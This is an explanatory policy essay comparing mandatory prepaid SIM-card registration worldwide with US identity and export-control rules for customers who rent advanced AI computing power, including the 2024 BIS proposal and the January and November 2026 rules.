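# Mandatory SIM-card registration as a precedent for identifying compute customers

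## How SIM registration works and where it applies

Mandatory SIM registration is a legal duty to record, and often to verify, the identity of anyone who takes out a prepaid mobile phone line. The SIM is the chip, or downloadable profile, that connects a phone to a network. Most governments now impose this duty, usually with the stated aim of fighting crime. The earliest law in the *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposes such laws, is South Africa's, from 2002. The two decades since then provide the largest body of experience with laws that require proof of identity to use digital infrastructure. Governments are now writing rules that require cloud companies and data-center operators to identify customers who rent advanced computing power, and phone registration is the nearest large precedent.

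Phone companies sold prepaid lines without asking for a name because prepaid customers buy credit in advance and can never owe anything. Customers on monthly contracts pay after making calls, so the operator needs to know whom to bill. The Council of the EU (2025), in a discussion paper for member states, noted that prepaid cards are sold in supermarkets and petrol stations without a contract and are among the cheapest ways to use a phone. Where the law doesn't require registration, a buyer can use the line as soon as they have paid for credit.

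*Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021* (Yongo, 2021), a report for the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, estimates that 72 percent of mobile connections worldwide were prepaid in 2020. The average was 94 percent in Africa and 47 percent in Europe. A rule about prepaid SIM cards therefore covers nearly all mobile connections in poorer countries, but a smaller share in richer ones.

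### Registration step by step

A buyer registers a SIM card at a shop, with a street agent or, increasingly, online. The seller asks for an identity document, records the name, address and document number, and often photographs or scans the document. Foreigners usually show a passport. Many sellers are small independent resellers, which makes the quality of the records hard to control, as the trade association GSMA observed in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016).

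The country's required check comes next, followed by activation. Under Thailand's 2014 procedure, as described by Privacy International, the vendor used a phone app to photograph the code on the SIM card and the buyer's identity card. The app sent both pictures to the telecom regulator's server, and the vendor could activate the line only after the regulator sent back an approval. Tanzania's original paper system of 2010 was looser, in that the line worked at once and the operator suspended it if the paperwork failed to arrive within 30 days.

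Chile has one of the newest SIM registration requirements, in force since August 20, 2026, which the newspaper El Mercurio describes in Grupo de Diarios América's *Fin al anonimato*. When a customer puts a SIM in a phone and tries to activate it, the operator redirects them to its registration page, where they enter their full name, home address, contact number and national identity or passport number, and go through an identity validation. The operator adds technical data such as the IMEI, the handset's serial number. People who already had an unregistered line are sent to the same page the next time they try to buy credit. Anyone who wants to register more than five SIMs has to appear in person, where staff also take biometric data. Other countries cap the number of SIMs a person can have. Pakistan's Supreme Court, for example, set the limit at five.

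The details then go into a register, and countries differ over who holds it. Yongo found that in 80 percent of the countries with a mandate, the operator keeps the records and hands over a customer's profile when the government asks, usually with a warrant. In another 7 percent, the operator must pass profiles to the government without a request. Zimbabwe's operators, for example, send theirs to the regulator's central database, where each entry stays until five years after the customer's contract ends. Retention periods vary widely. The consumer technology site Comparitech gives one year for Pakistan and three for Nigeria.

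Police use the register to request the name behind a phone number, taken perhaps from a victim's phone or a suspect's call list. In Chile they need a court order. In Saudi Arabia and North Korea the authorities need no warrant, according to *Liberty vs Security* (Bell, 2020), a survey for the telecom research firm TeleGeography.

In the last step, operators cut off lines that remain unregistered. This is sometimes done in stages, as in Niger, which blocked outgoing calls for three months before deactivating lines. It can also be done in bulk, and Pakistan's operators disconnected 27 million lines after a single re-registration drive.

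### Three grades of check

How far anyone can rely on the name in a register depends on the check that produced it.

At the lowest grade, the operator records the customer's details and nobody checks them against an official source. The clerk can compare the photograph with the customer's face, but has no good way to spot a forgery. The proof required can be modest. *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*, by the trade association GSMA, listed letters from a village chief among the documents that operators accept. Chad, where only about a fifth of people had identity papers in 2016, lets a person without them register if someone with papers vouches for them. Weak checks are a problem in richer countries too. GSMA reported that Australian law enforcement agencies found people could get round identity checks fairly easily because shops had trouble validating customers'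 documents.

In the middle grade, the operator also checks the customer's details against a state database. It submits the identity number and personal details and receives a yes or a no, normally without seeing anything else in the state's file. Ecuador and Rwanda both used this method in 2016. The check catches invented people and made-up numbers. It is weaker against someone using another person's genuine card, because it confirms that the cardholder exists without showing whether the customer is that person.

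Biometric verification, the strictest grade, is meant to close that gap. Pakistan introduced it for new lines in 2014, after a paper system begun in 2008 had proved unreliable. The customer gives a fingerprint in the shop, and the operator's equipment compares it in real time with the print in the national identity database. The system requires a near-complete national database and a fingerprint reader at every point of sale. In Bangladesh's rollout, about 10 percent of biometric matches failed, and according to GSMA, construction workers' fingerprints are often too worn to read. Verification, whether it uses biometrics or only a number, can also protect privacy, because the operator can store a confirmation that the check succeeded instead of a copy of the document.

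It is easy to confuse collecting a fingerprint with checking one. In 2016 Nigeria required a photograph and a fingerprint from every subscriber but had no database to compare them with. The print tied some individual to the line, which could help later if police had a suspect in hand. It did nothing to show that the name was true, and GSMA judged that professional criminals could still create false registrations. By verification, then, Nigeria's system belonged in the lowest grade, for all that it looked like Pakistan's. (Nigeria has since ordered operators to re-register customers against their national identity numbers.)

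In early 2021, by Yongo's count, only 13 percent of the countries with a mandate had operators validate identities against a government database or a token such as a smartcard. Eight percent, or about a dozen countries, required biometrics. Most of the world's experience with SIM registration up to that point was therefore with unverified registers. Biometric requirements have since become more common. Comparitech counted just over 35 countries with them in its 2024/25 update, though part of the difference probably comes from definitions. For example, Bell's 2020 list of 17 such countries included Singapore, which required a photograph and a scan of a photo ID.

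### Where registration applies

Most of the global counts come from GSMA, whose members have to run these systems and which holds that governments should not mandate them. In 2016 GSMA counted around 90 countries with mandatory registration. Theodorou, also of GSMA, reported 150 as of December 2018, including 50 in Africa. The count reached 155 in GSMA's *Access to mobile services 2020* and 157 in February 2021, when Yongo estimated that 93 percent of the world's prepaid SIM cards were in countries that required proof of identity. GSMA's policy handbook entry *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* gives a figure of about 160 governments at the end of 2020.

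New laws alone are unlikely to explain the jump of about 60 countries between 2016 and 2018. Privacy International's timeline shows new mandates in those years in Poland, Belgium, Malawi, Indonesia and few other places. The timeline is incomplete, but GSMA's researchers were probably also finding older laws that the first count had missed. Growth since 2018 has been slow, mainly because few countries remain without a mandate. The latest figures, from Comparitech's 2024/25 update and Grupo de Diarios América in August 2026, are both "more than 160". None of these lists is exact. For 2021, Privacy International listed the Bahamas and Samoa both with and without a mandate.

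Mandates are most common in Africa. All 17 jurisdictions in *SIM card registration in sub Saharan Africa* (2023), a benchmark by the regulatory research firm Cullen International, had one, many of them for over a decade. The EU has no common rule. In a separate benchmark, Cullen International found a registration duty in 19 of the 28 European countries it studied, with proposals pending in Latvia and Malta. Without waiting for the law, the Latvian operator Bite announced that it would stop selling prepaid cards on October 1, 2026, to limit the circulation of anonymous SIMs, according to Telecompaper's *Bite Latvia to stop selling prepaid SIMs*. CEPT, which coordinates European regulators, opened a project in June 2026 to map the national rules, *SIM card registration and KYC* (2026), and its report is due in November 2028.

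Many of the countries without a mandate are rich. Comparitech's list of them includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Israel and New Zealand. According to GSMA, the Czech, British and American governments considered a mandate and rejected it because they concluded that the loopholes and practical difficulties outweighed the merits. Romania's Constitutional Court struck down a registration law in 2020, the second time it had done so. Mauritius withdrew its requirement in December 2024.

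The US position may change. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already requires phone companies to know their customers but lets them choose how. In a draft notice of April 2026, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (FCC, 2026), the agency asked for comment on requiring companies to collect a name, physical address, government identity number and second phone number before starting service, and on whether prepaid lines should have a different standard. The notice adopted no final rules, and the requirement was still only a plan in July, according to *An FCC plan could end anonymous burner phones in the US* (Stan, 2026).

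### What governments want from it

Governments usually justify SIM registration as a way to fight crime and terrorism. Poland banned anonymous prepaid cards in a 2016 counterterrorism package, shortly before it hosted a NATO summit and a large Catholic youth gathering. Belgium's law of the same year followed terrorist attacks there. Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, said unregistered cards had helped the insurgent group Boko Haram in a war that had killed at least 10,000 Nigerians. Fraud is now the more common argument. Chile's government cites telephone scams, and the American proposal grew out of a campaign against illegal automated calls.

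Other aims are more local. Several Latin American governments worry most about stolen handsets, so they register the phone by its IMEI, either as well as the SIM card or instead of it. Romania's government argued that its ordinance, which the court struck down, would improve the emergency number. GSMA also found that some governments hoped to curb spam or verify customers' ages.

SIM registration also serves two purposes that have little to do with policing. One is to support mobile money, which are payment accounts tied to a phone number. Financial regulators require providers to verify a customer's identity before opening such an account, a process called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Pakistan's telecom and financial regulators agreed that a verified SIM registration would meet this requirement, so customers did not need a second check. The other purpose is to enroll people in a national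 identity system, which a mandate can achieve even if it has no effect on crime. People who would not otherwise get an identity card may get one to keep their phone service, and Yongo describes Nigeria's re-registration order as an effort to increase enrollment for the new national number. *PNG finalizes rules linking SIM cards to SevisPass digital ID* (Macdonald, 2026) reported that Papua New Guinea's government was finalizing rules to tie every SIM card to its new digital identity, with biometric verification and a 12-month transition.

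### Attribution and deterrence

Registration meant to fight crime could help through attribution, deterrence, or both. Attribution means linking a number to the person who used it, during or after an investigation. Deterrence means that people refrain from an act because they expect to be identified. Officials tend to promise both together. When President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the Philippine law in 2022, he said it would give police the tools to resolve crimes and strongly deter wrongdoing. The FCC separated the two more carefully, saying that collecting identities would keep some scammers off the network and make those who got on easier to identify.

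Attribution depends on an accurate register, but even an accurate entry names the person who registered the line, who may not be the one using it. In many countries the head of a household buys and activates SIM cards for the whole family, so the name gives investigators a lead, but they still have to establish who was using the phone. Some governments address this by holding the registered person responsible. Romina Garrido, Chile's undersecretary for telecommunications, told El Mercurio that registered users are responsible for any use of their lines. The Council of the EU pointed out that encrypted messaging services often require a phone number to open an account, so a name attached to the number may also identify the account holder.

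Deterrence depends on what would-be offenders believe. A poor register can deter people who think it is reliable, at least until they learn otherwise. Even an excellent register will not deter someone who expects to get a line in another person's name or who is in a country the police cannot reach.

Deterrence and attribution therefore require different evidence. Deterrence should be visible in crime figures, especially for offenses that need a phone, such as scam calls and bomb threats, when comparing the years before and after a mandate or countries with and without one. Evidence of attribution comes from case files, which can show how often police asked for a subscriber's name, how often the name was correct, and whether they could have found the person anyway through intercepted calls or location data. A flat crime rate is evidence against deterrence but is of little use in judging attribution.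 Frequent police requests show that investigators use the register, but not whether registration deterred anyone from committing a crime.

GSMA's often-repeated statement that no empirical evidence links registration to a fall in crime is only about the crime rate. The official case, as GSMA summarizes it, is that a name for every connection helps police catch criminals, and that catching them reduces crime. Registration could help police catch criminals without reducing crime. Asked whether Chile would evaluate its new rule, Garrido said the government should look at whether the rule had discouraged crime. That test would miss cases in which the register helped police solve a crime but did not discourage any.

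## What identity rules for compute customers require

Governments have asked who rents computing power because companies can avoid export controls on chips by renting the chips abroad, and because attackers rent servers to break into other people's systems. The US has the most detailed rules because its export law applies to the leading AI chips wherever they are. India and China also have identity rules for cloud services.

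The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years it did not restrict renting them. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It took the same view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data center in Malaysia, for example, and use it over the internet. The bureau said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the purpose of its latest rule was to close this route.

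The concern about cyberattacks is older. In the preamble to its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the bureau explained that foreign attackers rent American servers to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure, then quickly move to other rented servers. Some rent through foreign resellers that may keep no record of their customers, so investigators who serve a legal demand on a reseller may not be able to get the customer's name.

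A government trying to trace attackers can use a register of compute customers as it uses a SIM register, to look up a name after the fact. Export controls require identification before service begins, because the provider or the government has to decide whether the customer may have the service at all. SIM registration seldom involves that decision, since almost anyone with acceptable identity documents can get a SIM card.

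### The 2024 proposal

The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, extended the requirement to foreign resellers and added reporting on the training of large AI models. BIS published the proposal on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29.

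The proposed rule would have applied to any US provider of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which means processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, covers whole physical machines, virtual servers that share a machine, services that the provider manages for the customer, and free trials. It sets no minimum size, so someone renting a small virtual server for a hobby website would have been an IaaS customer, just like a company renting thousands of AI chips.

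Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program. The first step was to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. If everyone was a US person, the rest of the rules, including most of the record-keeping, did not apply. But providers would still have had to ask every customer, because they couldn't otherwise tell which ones were foreign, and the proposal required reasonable diligence in checking anyone who claimed to be American.

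The ownership test would have made it harder for foreigners to hide behind an American company. A firm registered in Delaware counts as a US person, but the provider would still have had to identify a foreigner who owned half of it. Because the threshold was 25 percent, if five foreigners each owned a fifth of a firm, the provider would have had to identify only those with substantial control.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider had to collect:

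- the full legal name, or every name under which a business operates;
- the address and the locations from which the customer would use the service;
- for a company, the country whose law it was formed under and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and telephone number.

The list also included the IP addresses from which the customer accessed or administered the account, and the date and time of each access. The provider could collect these only as the customer used the service, so they went well beyond the identity details that phone companies record when they sell a SIM card. Investigators can compare these records with the registered name, although an attacker can hide their own address by routing a connection through other machines.

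The proposal required providers to form a "reasonable belief" that they knew each customer's true identity. They could rely on documents, other methods or both, and they chose which documents to accept. The proposal did not require a biometric check or a match against a state database, so the minimum was close to the lowest grade of SIM registration check. Providers could have done much more, but a lax one could have met the requirement on paper. Providers also needed a procedure for refusing, restricting, monitoring or closing an account when verification failed.

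The provider would have kept the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used, and limited who could see them. As in most countries with SIM registration, the company would have held the register, and law enforcement would have had to ask for entries. Instead of the register, the Commerce Department would have received an annual certification describing the provider's methods and giving its number of customers and of unverified foreign accounts. The department could also have inspected a provider's written program on ten days' notice.

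Foreign resellers presented a harder problem, since they deal with the final customer and American regulators have little direct authority over them. The proposal would have required the US company supplying them to make sure that each reseller ran its own identification program, and to send the department a yearly certification for each. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations on US IaaS Providers*, noted that a provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship if it knew, or should have known, that a reseller had not fixed a problem. Phone companies also rely on independent sellers, but those sellers are normally in the same country as the regulator.

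The Commerce secretary could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for individual foreigners with a pattern of malicious activity, or for customers from a country where many people used American cloud services for attacks.

A provider could have avoided the identification program if the secretary approved its program for deterring abuse. The provider would have had to define warning signs, check its accounts for them and respond to any it found, for example by suspending an account or notifying the police. Cooperating with investigators and belonging to an industry group that shares threat data would have counted in its favor. The department was thus prepared to let providers monitor what customers do instead of identifying them, an option that SIM registration laws don't generally give operators.

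#### Reports on AI training

The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training, the second half of the proposal. A provider would have had to notify the department when a foreign person did business with it to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, including by finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets or tricking people into giving up passwords. The definition started from models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The department would have set the exact technical conditions in later rules, so that it could revise them as the technology changed. According to the news site FedScoop, the reports would have included the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address. Foreign resellers would have reported through the US provider that supplied them.

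Providers would have sent these reports to the government without a request or suspicion of a crime. To write them, providers would also have needed to know something about the customer's work. A name and a passport can't show whether a customer is training a language model or simulating the weather, so providers would have had to describe on the certification form how they would detect a relevant training run.

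#### Objections and outcome

Many companies disliked the breadth of the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, predicted that the rule would harm a wide range of businesses and users who value privacy, and would eventually damage national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's goal but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some commenters had made a similar point in 2021, when the Commerce Department first asked for views. They said capable attackers would know how to get past an identity check, which is also one of the main objections to SIM registration. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers based outside the United States.

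In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a middle position. They called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but wanted the department to delay the AI reports until allied countries had adopted similar rules. This seems right for the training reports in particular, since a company planning a large training run has good reason to compare providers in several countries.

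The proposal had not become law by March 2025, when AGORA still listed it as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the reseller and AI training provisions, but not his own 2021 order on identifying foreign customers. The two rules that BIS issued in 2026 instead used the agency's power over chips to impose duties on the people who buy and run them.

### The January 2026 chip-licensing rule

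The earlier of the two rules, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), made some exports to China easier. BIS had previously reviewed license applications for advanced chips bound for China under a presumption of denial. Since January 15, it has reviewed applications for some of these chips case by case. To qualify, chips must fall below set limits for speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is the bureau's main example.

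The applicant must meet many conditions to get this treatment, including several about people who would use the chips remotely. The applicant must obtain a description of the know-your-customer procedures of the "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the chips, and send it to BIS. Those procedures must keep out prohibited users, including military and military-intelligence bodies, weapons programs and parties on the US government's restricted lists.

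The applicant must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users of any rented capacity who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. If the recipient rents out capacity, the applicant must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will pass on model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

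In effect, the American exporter vouches for a Chinese company's knowledge of its own customers. The exporter has no contract with those customers and depends on what the company tells it. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but the customer records are likely to be in China.

The condition applies only to companies that want a license under the new policy, and BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year. It is therefore a term of sale for a small group of very large buyers rather than a general identity mandate. The government also sees the list of users before the chips leave the country, whereas most phone registers help the police only after an incident.

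### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The later rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals directly with renting. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout in place of artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. A company now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. BIS decides applications case by case.

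The rule covers any company that is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Sudan. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The locations of the data center and the customer's staff don't matter.

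Before November, an application to sell chips to such a subsidiary outside China faced a presumption of denial under the January rule, but according to Wiley, nothing in the export rules stopped the subsidiary from renting the same chips. The bureau disagrees about at least some past arrangements. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes the interim final rule's statements about the legal status of those arrangements as significant but contestable.

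#### How much computing power counts

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. A data center would therefore reach the threshold by providing about 760 H100s to covered companies, or 95 servers with the usual eight chips each.

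Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. The fastest chip that qualifies for case-by-case review under the January rule has a TPP just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach it. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 would reach the threshold. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve.

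Even so, this is far more than an ordinary business or research group rents. Academic researchers suggested in 2023 that know-your-customer rules should apply only to the largest users of computing power. The November rule is much closer to that idea than the 2024 proposal was.

A threshold gives customers a reason to divide their orders. The rule counts computing power across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work among themselves as a single system, so an operator can't avoid a license by placing 400 chips in each of two connected buildings. Chips at unconnected companies do not appear to count together, so a Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and stay under the threshold at each. Splitting the order would make it hard to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It would interfere much less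 with running a finished model for many users, which BIS also wants to restrict.

The rule is less clear about several covered customers at one site. The preamble refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". A provider can ignore small customers if each company has its own allowance, but it needs to know their nationality if the rule counts them together, because fifty Chinese firms with 20 H100s each would then exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster names how to add up customers' access as a key issue for comments, and suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest.

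The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption depends on what the customer uses the chips for, so a provider that wants to rely on it has to learn that purpose as well as the customer's name.

#### What a provider has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge". In US export law, a company has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look at the facts. Never asking who owns its customers therefore does not protect a data center operator from liability. But an operator that checks carefully and still gets a false answer has a reasonable defense.

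The summary of the rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it does not list required details. The provider must correctly determine who the customer's parent company is, but can largely choose how to do so.

The duty to investigate also falls on chip exporters, who must ask a data center about its customers before shipping. The data center must look beyond the company that signs the contract, because the rule covers indirect access, such as capacity that a middleman rents and sublets. If a data center begins serving covered customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule still covers chips placed inside foreign-made equipment.

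The two facts that matter most are how much computing power a customer buys and who its ultimate parent is. The amount is easy to establish because the provider bills for it. The parent is harder to establish. It may be several holding companies away from the customer, in countries that do not publish ownership records, and it can change when someone sells shares. An honest customer could prove its own identity with genuine documents and a director present in person, and the provider might still not know the parent.

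#### Deadlines and reactions

Data centers already providing large amounts of computing power to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", meaning they could lose access to new American chips. This threat gives BIS some influence over foreign operators that would otherwise be hard to reach. BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it listed import restrictions among the possible consequences.

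The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, about four weeks before the license deadline for existing services. The rule is already in force because BIS used its authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it without first asking for comments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it as "an important step" in a statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

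A rule that an agency can issue this quickly is also fairly easy to undo. The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

### Three customers compared

Under the 2024 proposal, an American company renting one small virtual server to a student in Germany, for example, would have recorded the student's name, address, payment details, phone number and IP addresses, checked the student's identity, and kept the file for two years after the account closed. Under the November rule, the company has almost no reason to ask the student anything, because the student has no Chinese parent company and uses very little computing power.

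A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen might want 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian-owned data center. The 2024 proposal covered American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian operator that had bought its chips outright would not have had to identify anyone. Under the November rule, the operator would need a license because 1,000 H100s total about 15,800,000 TPP and the customer's ultimate parent is in China. The operator would have to find out who the parent is but might never learn the names of the people who use the chips.

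The third customer is a hacker who rents ten ordinary servers under a false name and leaves after a week. Such hackers were the main target of the 2021 order and the 2024 proposal, and they are the compute customers most like the anonymous phone users whom SIM registration is meant to expose. The November rule does not affect this hacker, because the servers contain no advanced AI chips, and even if they did, ten of them would fall far below the threshold.

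## The case against SIM registration

Privacy campaigners, mobile operators and lawyers have all criticized SIM registration, for different reasons. Put together, their strongest argument runs as follows:

1. People who plan crimes can avoid registration. They can get a line in someone else's name, use a foreign SIM card or make calls over the internet.
2. Ordinary users can't avoid it without giving up their phones, and people without identity papers may lose service altogether.
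3. The register creates dangers of its own, because governments can use it to watch people and criminals can steal it.
4. Nobody has shown that registration reduces crime.
5. A government that puts a burden on everyone should first show that the burden achieves something.

It follows that governments should not require registration until they have evidence that it works. This conclusion doesn't depend on registration being useless, so someone who accepts all five statements could still change their mind if a good study found a large fall in crime.

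The claim that criminals easily escape the register is in some tension with the claim that governments can use it to find dissidents. A register accurate enough to identify a protester should also identify some thieves. Critics can answer that a professional fraudster will make the effort and break the law to avoid registration, while a protester may not. This answer is convincing for organized crime, but less so for someone who makes a threatening call in anger from their own phone.

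### Anonymity and surveillance

Privacy International is mainly worried about what a government can do with a good register. A phone operator can already see that a number was near a demonstration and which other numbers it called. Registration links that number to a named person. According to Privacy International's *101*, an explainer on SIM registration, this removes what may be the only protection that whistleblowers, journalists and opposition politicians have in a repressive country. Registration also affects people who use social media under a pseudonym, since most accounts now require a phone number.

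Privacy International is also concerned that officials can combine the register with other records. They could match phone numbers with health data to find people with HIV, for example, or with political activity in a country with ethnic tensions. The group presents these as possibilities rather than documented cases. It adds that many countries have little law to prevent them, citing a GSMA figure that only 59 percent of countries that require registration have a privacy or data protection framework. Without such a law, a later government could keep the data indefinitely and use it for something else.

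Privacy International also relies on a 2015 report by David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye recommended that states not make identification a condition of access to digital communications, and he specifically named SIM registration.

Better identity checks would not meet these objections, because a register that matches every phone line to a fingerprint is far more useful for surveillance than one full of false names. Even if crime fell, Privacy International would still ask whether the benefit justified ending anonymous calls for everyone.

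### The operators' objections

GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) accepts that registration has benefits, including access to mobile money and online government services, but argues that people will register voluntarily to get them. In Finland, which had no mandate, three operators let customers register for a mobile signature that they could use with banks, shops and public offices. If voluntary registration can deliver these benefits, the main remaining reason to make it mandatory is to reduce crime, and GSMA found no evidence that mandates do so.

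People who want to hide from the police won't register by choice, so GSMA's voluntary alternative makes sense only if a mandate would also fail to reach them.

Registration costs operators money. They have to train shop staff, store documents, run publicity campaigns and cut off customers who don't register. GSMA put the cost of Australia's system at about $10 million a year for the industry, and the cost of Pakistan's planned biometric equipment at $24 million. In Turkey, the regulator fined all three operators for failing to keep proper records of customers' identities, which GSMA considered unfair to companies whose customers had shown forged or stolen documents. The Philippines adopted a mandate in 2022, although operators had opposed one in 2013, arguing that the country had no reliable identification system and that nobody had shown a deterrent effect.

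Still, operators can also gain from a register. Nigeria let them use registration data for targeted marketing, and GSMA reported that many more customers took up their offers as a result. The industry's financial interest is a reason to check its claim that evidence is lacking, but any government with a good evaluation could refute that claim by publishing the evaluation.

GSMA also differs from Privacy International in recommending that countries with a mandate let operators check customers' details against a government database. A more accurate register would address many of the operators' complaints but add to the privacy campaigners' worries.

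### Doubts about the security rationale

In *Missed Connections*, which examines the rationale for SIM registration in terms of international law and police work, the lawyer Tarun Krishnakumar accepts that terrorists reportedly used unregistered prepaid phones in attacks in Paris and an attempted bombing in New York. But Krishnakumar finds no public evidence that such phones do more harm to security than registered ones, and describes the evidence that governments do offer as largely anecdotal. These examples show that anonymous phones were convenient for terrorists, but not that the attackers would have been stopped or caught sooner if the shop had asked for a passport.

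Krishnakumar works through four hypothetical investigations, including a bomb plot and an attack by a lone actor, and asks what would have to be true for registration data to help. Krishnakumar also considers whether mandatory registration is compatible with the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which bars states from arbitrarily interfering with privacy.

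Krishnakumar also points out that the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have no mandate, although all three are frequent targets of terrorism and have sophisticated security services. This is some evidence that a mandate is unnecessary, but those services may do without a register because they have other ways to identify a caller. A police force with fewer resources might benefit more from one.

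### Governments that declined or withdrew

The United Kingdom has considered registration several times and has given the fullest reasons for declining. In 2002 a trade minister, Douglas Alexander, told Parliament that people could easily falsify a registration and that a mandate would disadvantage those who could afford only a cheap phone (Hansard, *Pre-pay telephones*, 2002). After the London bombings of July 2005, a group of experts from the police, the intelligence agencies and communications companies reconsidered the question. Lord West, the security minister, reported in 2007 that the group had found compulsory registration would bring no significant new benefits to investigations and would make existing voluntary schemes less effective. West didn't explain the second point, but people who register by choice have little reason to lie, and a mandate would probably mix false entries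 with the true ones.

This is probably the critics' best official evidence, because it concerns attribution, for which a register seems most useful, and because the agencies that would have used the register took part. However, the experts' report is confidential, so nobody outside government can check their reasoning. The group also included companies that would have had to pay for the system.

Later ministers kept to the same position. The Home Office minister David Hanson wanted firm evidence that a scheme would work before considering legislation (Whittingdale, *Mobile Phones*). Answering a parliamentary question, Baroness Williams said the experts' findings remained valid (UKPOL, *Viscount Waverley*, 2016). But in a 2020 report on gangs that use dedicated phone lines to sell drugs in smaller towns, the police inspectorate said anonymous SIM cards enabled crime and asked the Home Office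 to commission a review by the end of the year. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, responded in *History repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* that criminals could have someone else buy the card.

GSMA's 2013 paper also lists the Czech Republic, New Zealand, Romania and Canada among the governments that considered a mandate and decided against it. GSMA acknowledges that these governments had not published their detailed assessments, but says reports cited a lack of evidence that registration would significantly help criminal investigations as a key reason. It has since named loopholes and practical difficulties as further reasons in the Czech case. It gives no separate reason for New Zealand or Romania, and Romania's government later issued the ordinance that the Constitutional Court struck down. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than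 the British one.

In 2012 the European Commission invited all EU member states, some of which already had SIM registration laws, to describe the actual or potential benefits. After examining the replies, Cecilia Malmström, the home affairs commissioner, said there was no evidence of a need for a common EU approach, either for criminal investigations or for the single market. She was ruling out an EU-wide law, not saying that national laws had failed. Still, governments that already required registration had a good opportunity to make their case, and they didn't persuade the Commission.

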